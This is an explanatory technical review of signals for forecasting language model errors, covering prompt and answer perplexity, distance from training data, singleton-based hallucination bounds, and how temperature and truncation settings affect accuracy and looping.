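| What varied | Task | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
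|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Decoding a cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Correct answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Version of the task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encoding in a cipher | 21% | 11% |

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

For a simple cipher, only one message fits the input, so P(input | answer) should be zero for every other message. But a model estimates this probability imperfectly, so several messages remain possible, and P(answer) then favours the most ordinary one. For example, when the correct message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is a fluent sentence, so its perplexity may well be low.

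These findings are less useful for forecasting than the large gaps suggest, because the biggest effects come from the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance. The probability of the input is known in advance, but it had a smaller effect, and no significant effect for GPT-3.5 on the encoding task.

The same team repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared but returned when the tasks were harder. The model also wrote more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was improbable.

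### Predicting individual failures

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested how well prompt perplexity predicts whether a model will fail on a single question, using three models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.59 to 0.62 on trivia, 0.58 to 0.60 on science questions and 0.53 to 0.54 on school mathematics. Signals from inside the models did better on average.

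One likely reason for these low values is that familiar wording doesn't make a question easy. "What will the weather be in Paris a year from today?" uses everyday words, but no model can answer it reliably.

The usefulness of prompt perplexity also varies with the task. For Llama 2, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose the perplexity threshold that best separated fabricated from faithful answers in their training data (*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*). On new data, the threshold classified 92% of cases correctly for turning data into text, but only 50% for translation.

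The perplexity of the model's own answer predicts failure somewhat better than the perplexity of the prompt. For the largest of Chen and colleagues' models, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 on school mathematics, compared with 0.54 for the prompt. But the model had to write the answer first, which took almost ten seconds per question. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.78 for answer perplexity across eight sets of questions and two models. Some entropy-based measures did slightly better on a few of these sets.

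Low perplexity does not guarantee accuracy in longer texts either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between perplexity and accuracy in generated texts about science. Models fine-tuned with a privacy method often wrote text that had lower perplexity but was less factually accurate.

Some failures lower perplexity. In a small set of texts examined in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest values, and a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. An alarm for high perplexity would therefore miss a model that repeats itself endlessly. An alarm for unusually low perplexity is possible, but it usually goes off too late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, the log-probability of recent output identified failing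 responses with an AUROC of 0.996 but rarely gave a warning before the failure began.

### Why a wrong answer can have low perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that this problem is unavoidable for a wide class of language models. Their proof uses a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones:

1. Suppose that a model can copy a certain string correctly at any length, and gives every correct digit a high probability.
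2. Change one digit of the string. If the string is long, this is a tiny change to the input, and an earlier theorem shows that it barely changes the model's next-token probabilities.
3. The model therefore writes the original string again and gets the changed digit wrong.
4. In the correct copy of the new string, one digit has a very low probability and all the others have high ones. Perplexity averages over all the digits, so the effect of the error shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

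Suppose the model gives the changed digit a probability of 0.001 and every other correct digit 0.999. The perplexity of the correct copy is then as follows.

| Length of the string | Original string | String with one changed digit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 1.001 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 digits | 1.001 | 1.008 |
| 100,000 digits | 1.001 | 1.001 |

These values are for the reference answer. The perplexity of the model's own answer is even less useful. The model gave a probability of 0.999 to every digit it wrote, including the wrong one, so the perplexity of its answer is 1.001 at every length.

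Veličković and colleagues tested the argument on a small model trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string with a one at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while its perplexity approached that of the first. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

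### Confident and hesitant models

Averaging is only part of the problem. Veličković and colleagues also considered a model that answers yes-or-no questions, with accuracy a and the same confidence c in every answer. The logarithm of its perplexity on the correct answers is

L = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Three imaginary models show what can go wrong.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
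|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| 91% | 99.9% | 1.86 |

The least accurate model has the best perplexity, and the most accurate one has the worst. The first model is usually right, but it assigns such low probability to its correct answers that they improve its perplexity only slightly. The third has poor perplexity because each confident error carries a very large penalty.

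A second model with confidence c′ matches the perplexity of the first if its accuracy is

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

For the hesitant model with 90% accuracy, L is 0.551. A model with 80% confidence matches its perplexity at only 76% accuracy, while a model with 99.9% confidence needs 92%. A model with 80% confidence and an accuracy between 76% and 90% would therefore have lower perplexity than the hesitant model despite being wrong more often.

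This analysis is about choosing between models, but it is also relevant to warnings. If a model is equally confident in all its answers, they all have the same perplexity, and the AUROC is 0.5.

To see how often perplexity misleads, the researchers trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On strings as long as those in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, close to ideal. A warning would be most useful on unfamiliar input, but on strings of 128 digits, eight times the training maximum, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

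### Averaging over thousands of tokens

Long prompts have the same averaging problem. Suppose a prompt contains a document of 10,000 tokens and a question of 20 tokens, and the average log-probability per token is −2 in both. If a stranger question lowers the question's average to −6, the question's perplexity rises from 7.39 to 403, but the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only from 7.39 to 7.45. Software can avoid this by calculating the perplexity of the question alone, given the document.

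A model can also predict most words in a long text well from just the few sentences before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens of context, had a perplexity similar to models built for much longer texts.

One proposed remedy, LongPPL, gives more weight to tokens whose prediction depends on distant context, but it is no improvement for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with how well each way worked, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Chen and colleagues tried using only the most surprising token of a prompt, which gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57, slightly worse on average than perplexity. That token may just be a rare name.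 *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) instead picks out the pivotal words in advance and checks whether they account for the difference in perplexity between two nearly identical sentences. This is useful for research, but in monitoring, the pivotal words are rarely known in advance.

### A small restriction that ruins an answer

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, found a failure that has little to do with improbable text. They asked seven models to explain or analyse something under a restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The models mostly obeyed, but ratings of their answers' comprehensiveness fell by 14% to 48%, depending on the model. In a smaller check with three of the models, the restricted answers contained only half of the factual claims in the normal answers.

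The models could write fuller answers under the same restrictions. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, they kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they answered directly. The researchers then calculated the perplexity of all three kinds of answer using the *base* version of each model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

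| Model family | Normal answer | Direct answer under the ban | Rewritten answer | Rewritten relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 times |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 times |
| Qwen | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 times |

For Llama and Mistral, the fuller text was not much less probable than a normal answer, so low probability is unlikely to explain why the models failed to write it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the failure to instruction training, because the base models showed no consistent loss under the same bans.

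Perplexity would also be a poor warning sign for this failure. A threshold of 2.4 would flag Llama's poor direct answers, but it would miss Mistral's and flag Mistral's fuller answers instead. This comparison uses averages over only 20 answers of each kind, and individual answers probably overlap more. The restriction itself is a better warning condition because software can look for it in the prompt and have the model write freely first.

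### Getting the probabilities

Calculating prompt perplexity takes one pass of the prompt through the model, but it requires the probability of every input token. Open-weight models provide these probabilities, but a commercial interface may return probabilities only for output tokens, or none at all.

A developer can then score the prompt with an open-weight model instead. The result measures how familiar the prompt is to that model, whose training data may differ from that of the model in use. Perplexities from different models are also not directly comparable, partly because models split text into tokens differently.

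Word frequency is a cheaper substitute, and Lu and colleagues used it to sort their paraphrases. If f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of a sentence's K words in a large collection of text, then

sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

If the frequency of each word in a text is written as a proportion, one divided by the geometric mean of these frequencies is the text's perplexity under a very simple model that ignores word order. This measure can detect rare words but not a strange arrangement of common ones.

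Either substitute needs to be tested against recorded failures of the model in use. The test should compare prompts of similar length and type, because short texts give the model less context and so tend to have higher perplexity.

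## Distance from the training data

Low perplexity is indirect evidence that a model has seen similar text before. A more direct approach is to measure how far an input lies from the model's training data. Models learn from examples, so they should make more mistakes on input unlike any of those examples. Researchers call such input *out of distribution*.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, use a common definition. An input x is out of distribution if

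p(x) < ε

where p(x) is its probability under the distribution that produced the training inputs and ε is a small threshold. This works well for a model with one narrow job. If a model has learned to summarise BBC news articles, a cooking recipe is clearly outside its training distribution. Even an article from another publisher can be far enough outside to cause trouble. Such models often summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

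People outside the company that trained a general language model usually cannot estimate p(x), the probability of an input under the training distribution, because companies rarely publish their training data. The data are also so broad that it is hard to find a kind of text that is certainly missing. Training also has several phases, first on huge amounts of web text and then on example conversations and feedback, so an input may be common in one phase and absent from another.

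In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own small model on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so any text with typos is outside the training distribution. People who use someone else's model have to rely on stand-ins.

| Stand-in | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the fact or task | Count documents in a public collection of web text | The model's own training data may differ |
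| Date | Compare dates in the question with the training cutoff | Many questions about recent events contain no date |
| Language | Identify the language and look up its share of web text | Knowledge may carry over from other languages |
| Distance in representation space | Compare hidden states with those of reference texts | Needs a reference set and usually access to the model's internals |

The training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, has the clearest link to failure. A model cannot reliably name the winner of an election held after its cutoff unless the user or a search tool supplies the answer. The answer to a question that contains no date, such as "Who is the prime minister of Japan?", may also have changed since the cutoff. But a mathematics problem written after the cutoff may require no new facts.

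### Rare facts

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 32 models remembered facts from web pages that standard quality filters discard. They looked for pages that contradict each other and wrote 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The models answered without documents or search tools. A response failed if it contained none of the documented answers or included a wrong one.

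The three strongest models failed on only 2% to 3% of the questions, while every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed on more than 40%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% for the smallest model to 8.5% for the largest. Rarity is therefore a much weaker warning for large models. However, even the best model failed on 48% of the questions when leaving out one of the documented answers counted as a failure.

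Frequency predicted failure to some extent. Pan and colleagues counted the web pages that supported each answer. When the count for the more common answer was one standard deviation higher, the failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower. They call these counts a proxy for frequency in the models' training data, which they could not see.

Some of these facts may not be very rare. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia also supported each answer, and Mother Teresa's birthday is not obscure. The strongest models might do worse on facts that appear on only one little-known page.

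The subject of a question is easier to check than how often a fact appears in the training data. On average, the models gave all the documented answers to 39% of questions about people, organisations and events, but to only 6% of those about consumer products and services. One possible reason is that developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data.

### Facts seen once

Some facts never appear in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the facts that appear exactly once to estimate how common these missing facts are.

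Suppose a small training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of people who appear only once. The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear once divided by the total number of statements, here 2/10, or 20%. It also estimates how often the next statement will be about somebody new. If we remove one of the ten statements at random and treat it as the next one, it is about a new person only if it is one of the two statements whose facts appear once, which happens 20% of the time.

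Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday it has never seen, and a guess is nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18% if there are 100 million statements, but the guaranteed minimum is only 8% if there are one million. The usual summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, is an approximation for very large training sets.

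The bound includes the calibration term because a model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". Such a model would imitate its training text poorly, and next-token training discourages this behavior. The bound therefore applies to base models. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving it no credit.

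The bound provides very little information about a single question. It applies to the average error over questions that come up as often as they did in training, and only for facts that follow no pattern. The model may still get the singletons right, because each of them appeared once in its training data. They only help to estimate how many other facts were missing from that data. A forecast based on the singleton rate would give every birthday question the same risk, so it could not be used to choose which answers to check.

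### Two ways to measure distance

Distance in representation space gives each input its own score. Software usually averages a text's hidden states over all its tokens to get one point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then measures its distance from the points for reference texts.

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The *Mahalanobis distance* D corrects for this:

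D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new point, μ is the average of the reference points and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how the directions are correlated. In two dimensions, with an average of (0, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.8, the reference points form a narrow cloud that rises from left to right. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 units from the centre, but D² is 4.4 for the first, which lies along the cloud, and 40 for the second, which lies far off to the side.

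The *nearest-neighbour distance* uses individual reference points instead of their average:

dₖ(x) = distance from x to its k-th closest reference point

Nearest-neighbour distance works better than Mahalanobis distance when the reference texts form separate groups. Suppose three reference points are at (−3, −1), (−3, 0) and (−3, 1), and three more are at (3, −1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). A new point at (0, 0) is at the average of the six, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, which would indicate the most familiar text possible. Yet it lies in the empty space between the groups, 3 units from its second-nearest neighbour. A point at (3, 0.5), inside the right-hand group, is only 0.5 units from its second-nearest neighbour.

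Correcting for direction makes a large difference on real text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 toxic texts with 10,000 harmless ones. Mahalanobis distance from the harmless texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, while ordinary distance reached 0.733. This test did not involve wrong answers.

The full detector, which uses nearest neighbours, was trained only on harmless English text, but its performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. This consistency is useful in a safety filter, but it also suggests that such distances may barely change when the language is unfamiliar. A developer worried about rare languages should therefore check the language separately.

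### Comparing an answer with correct answers

In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance predicts wrong answers. LPDS, short for logic-preserving difficulty scaling, uses templates that keep the reasoning in a problem the same while changing the names, objects and numbers. In one template, someone peels shrimps at a fixed rate and fries them in batches, and the problem is to find the total time. If they peel 6 per minute and each batch of 30 takes 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. Another version might have 120 onions and different speeds, but the steps are the same.

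The researchers took 100 templates from each of three datasets: GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics), FinChain (finance) and EngTrace (engineering). They generated 1,000 versions of each template and tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and measured how far this average was from the same model's correct answers to other versions of the template.

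They compared this with answer perplexity and with *self-certainty*, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. They also tried a simple text comparison, which measures the share of words, numbers and symbols that must change to turn the answer into the closest correct one. Llama-3.1-8B had the following AUROCs.

| Signal | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
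|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the answer | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Text comparison | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance of the answer (k = 10) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Low self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| High perplexity of the answer | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the problem | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

These scores are more convincing than most because Mondorf and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each template and then averaged the results, so differences between templates can't inflate the scores. Some differences in difficulty remain within a template, since one version may have more awkward numbers than another.

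The last row is the most important for forecasting because the distance of the problem itself is available before the model writes anything. That distance was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58 across all the models and datasets. Distance becomes a useful signal only once the answer is complete, and by then it partly measures the mistake. In the examples the researchers examined, answers at a medium distance typically contained small arithmetic errors, while the most distant ones often had badly wrong reasoning.

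The advantage over the other signals varied between models. These are the results on school mathematics.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance of the answer | Low self-certainty | High perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
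| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

All the models, including Llama-3.1-8B, tended to have *lower* perplexity on their wrong answers to these problems, so the AUROCs for high perplexity are below 0.5. An alarm for low perplexity would have reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Phi-4, so perplexity was more informative than the table suggests. But the direction of this relationship varied between datasets, and distance from the training data still predicted errors better.

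The method needs a reference set of up to 200 answers to versions of the same problem, all known to be correct. Even 200 points are too few to determine a full covariance matrix in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the calculation requires extra assumptions. The answers should also come from the model being tested. When the reference answers came from other models, the AUROC of the text comparison for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.76 to between 0.62 and 0.67.

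These requirements rule out most chatbot conversations, where hardly any question comes up 200 times. The method might suit a company that has a model process thousands of similar invoices and can check the first few hundred by hand. The company could then hold back any unusual answer before someone acts on it.

LPDS also uses distance to search for failures. In each of 15 rounds, the search changes one detail of a problem and keeps the 16 versions with the greatest distance. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the versions the search tried than on the original problems, compared with 9.7% lower on randomly chosen versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Random tests would have made both models look more reliable than they were. However, Llama-3.1-70B solved 42% of the versions in the most distant 5%.

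### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Averaging a text's hidden states can hide what is unusual about it. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, where each token's hidden state is two numbers. In every familiar text, one hidden state is near (1, 1) and the other is near (−1, −1). In every unfamiliar text, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average near (0, 0), so no distance based on the average can tell them apart, even though every hidden state in an unfamiliar text is far from those in familiar texts.

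AP-OOD replaces the plain average of token embeddings with several weighted averages. It learns a set of directions from familiar text. For each direction, it gives more weight to tokens whose embeddings point that way, then compares the resulting average with the same weighted average over the whole training set.

The main test used a model that summarises BBC articles. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar inputs, AP-OOD missed 13% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while Mahalanobis distance missed 92%. Averaged over four kinds of unfamiliar text, the AUROC was 0.99 for AP-OOD and 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller for a model that translates English into French, where the averages were 0.75 and 0.71. All these models were small, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work, partly because p(x) is hard to define.

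Suresh and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. Unfamiliar text tends to activate more features, including rare ones, and the autoencoder often reconstructs its hidden states less accurately. The energy score combines both effects:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

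Here x is the hidden state, x̂ is the reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 points per unit of strength, and one that is active 20% of the time adds 1.4. Software can calculate the score before the model starts its answer.

With the small model trained on stories, the AUROCs for telling text with typos from clean text were as follows.

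| Words with a typo | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.573 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.784 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more, probably because its training data already contained many typos.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong answers

A detector that recognises unfamiliar input almost perfectly may still be poor at predicting errors. Suresh and colleagues added typos to the exam questions in MMLU. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 82.1% on the clean questions, 74.9% when 5% of the words had a typo and 68.8% when 75% did. More than half of the loss had occurred by the 5% level, so how unusual the input looks is a poor guide to how likely the model is to fail. On a newer version of the test, designed to exclude questions that models might have memorised, the total loss was about 6 points instead of 13.

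Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 questions to GPT-4o mini are full of typos, and that a perfect detector flags exactly those. At the accuracies on the original test, the model would answer 312 (31%) of the flagged questions incorrectly, along with 1,611 of the others. The detector would therefore miss 84% of the errors. Its AUROC would be 1 for detecting typos but only 0.54 for predicting errors.

Most of the failures that a distance measure misses would be on ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it always answered 2 or 3. They suspect that the main problem is the model itself, which reads tokens rather than letters, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. In another test, they used a familiar wording to ask for a rare fact, Adam Kalai's birthday, and told DeepSeek-V3 to answer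 only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Unfamiliarity is most useful as a warning when it means the model lacks something it needs, such as a fact from after its training cutoff. In that case, supplying the missing document might help. If the model has trouble with unusual versions of a task, a developer can train it on more of them. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions it had got wrong, then tested it on versions held back from the training. Training on the least distant third of the versions it had got wrong raised its accuracy from 69% to 73%, and training on the most distant third raised it to 83%. A random selection raised it to 86%, and the best planned mixture raised it to 88%.

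## Sampling settings

Sampling settings control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. They usually stay the same for thousands of inputs, whereas perplexity and distance from the training data vary from one input to the next. Developers often choose the settings themselves, and a bad choice can cause failures on inputs that the model would otherwise handle well.

### Temperature and truncation

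The next-token probabilities come from a score that the model computes for each token. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *temperature*, then

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
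| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Higher temperatures move probability from the most likely token to the others. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

*Truncation* removes improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the largest. At temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2, A and B add up to only 0.81, so top-p also keeps C. Top-k with k = 2 drops C at any temperature.

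A developer knows the sampling settings before a run starts, but a setting that is the same for every query predicts the same risk for every query, so its AUROC within one deployment is exactly 0.5. Such a setting can only predict which of two deployments will fail more often.

### A test with 172 billion tokens

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 open-weight models questions about documents in their context. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so it could also mark the answers without a human or a second model. Some questions could be answered from a single document, and others required combining several. A third group was about things that appeared in no document, or details that a particular document left out, to test whether the model would make something up.

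Roig ran every model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times each. Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000.

Temperature 0 gave the best accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, but the gain was usually small. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy at a model's best and worst temperatures differed by a median of about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

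Roig also concludes that temperature 0 increases fabrication for most models, because one of the higher temperatures had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations. This is weak evidence, because there were three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, temperature 0 would have the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations, but it had the lowest rate in 42 of them.

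Fabrication depended much more on the model and on context length than on sampling settings. With each model at its best settings, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 3.2% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000, though the five models that fabricated least at 32,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000. A model that was good at finding facts could still fabricate often. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but Llama made up answers to 50% of the trick questions and GLM to 3%.

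Temperature had its clearest effect on endless loops. Roig counted a response as a loop if it reached the maximum length. Loops were rare at 32,000 tokens, but some models looped often in longer contexts. The table shows the percentage of responses that looped.

| Model | Context | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
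| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For GLM 4.7, loops were 48 times as frequent at temperature 0 as at 1.0. The ratio is large mainly because loops almost disappeared at 1.0. The drop for Llama 3.1 8B matters more in practice, since 12 fewer responses in every 100 looped.

### Why low temperatures cause loops

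Reasoning models are especially prone to loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open-weight reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it repeated a long phrase at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. Small models trained on a larger model's output looped far more than the larger model did. At low temperature, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B.

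Their explanation is that a small model may fail to learn which step comes next but easily learns to repeat itself. Suppose at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable option, so at temperature 0 the student does it every time. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the loops appeared at low temperatures as predicted.

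A higher temperature gets the student model out of the loop, but the model still hasn't learned the correct step. Consistent with this, the OpenThinker students generated much longer responses than their teacher even at temperatures where loops had mostly disappeared. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

Looping also depends on problem difficulty. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest. In an equal mix of these attempts, difficulty would predict loops with an AUROC of 0.72 at this fixed temperature.

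*Quantization*, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, can make loops more common. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut its loop rate from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The same change made little difference to the smaller Qwen3-8B at two bits. At both temperatures, its accuracy was 16% to 17%, and nearly every response looped or exhausted its token budget.

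### Answers that never arrive at high temperatures

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested the effect of raising the temperature. Thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters answered school mathematics questions and harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Typical defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is higher than most deployments use.

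When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, the share of responses that hit the token limit or contained no recognisable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that chose a wrong option did not rise. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled a sample of the responses without knowing the model or temperature. Among the sampled Llama-3.1-8B responses that hit the limit, it labelled all those at 1.3 as degenerate text and all those at 0.7 as coherent but cut off.

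A calculation shows how such a small change in temperature could do so much damage. Suppose that at every step one sensible token has a score of 20 and 100,000 nonsensical ones each have a score of 0. The chance of picking a nonsensical token is 0.02% per step at temperature 1 and 2% at 1.3. Over an answer of 400 tokens, the chance of picking at least one rises from 8% to almost 100%, and each one stays in the context for the rest of the answer. Top-k sampling with k = 40 would cut the chance over the whole answer to 0.3% at temperature 1.3.

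La Rosa's truncation results are consistent with this. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation method improved accuracy for the fragile models tested, and the best method for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. At 0.7 and 1.0, no method reliably improved on plain sampling for the non-fragile models.

Temperature can predict failure fairly well across deployments that use different temperatures. A 16-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 38.0% on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.7 and 5.3% at 1.3. If half of all queries ran at each temperature, temperature alone would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.74.

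A developer can also find fragile models without knowing any correct answers by running the same questions at two temperatures and comparing how many responses hit the token limit. The comparison is necessary because some models are just wordy. For example, OLMo-3 hit the limit on 47% of its MMLU-Pro responses even at a temperature of 0.7.

The study used only 50 questions per task, and all of the MMLU-Pro questions in the main test were about business. Fragility seems to depend on later training. Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38, although both have the same base model.

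### Little effect within the usual range

Other studies have mostly found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 makes little difference. Renze and Guven found no significant effect in that range when they tested nine models on multiple-choice problems, according to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic look for faults in engineering requirements at five temperatures. Error rates shifted only modestly and in no consistent direction, despite ample room for improvement, as the best Anthropic model typically found only 47% of the problems that experts had identified. *GYROval* (2026) also found no significant differences between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings in eleven models, but it tested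 cultural values, where no answer is correct.

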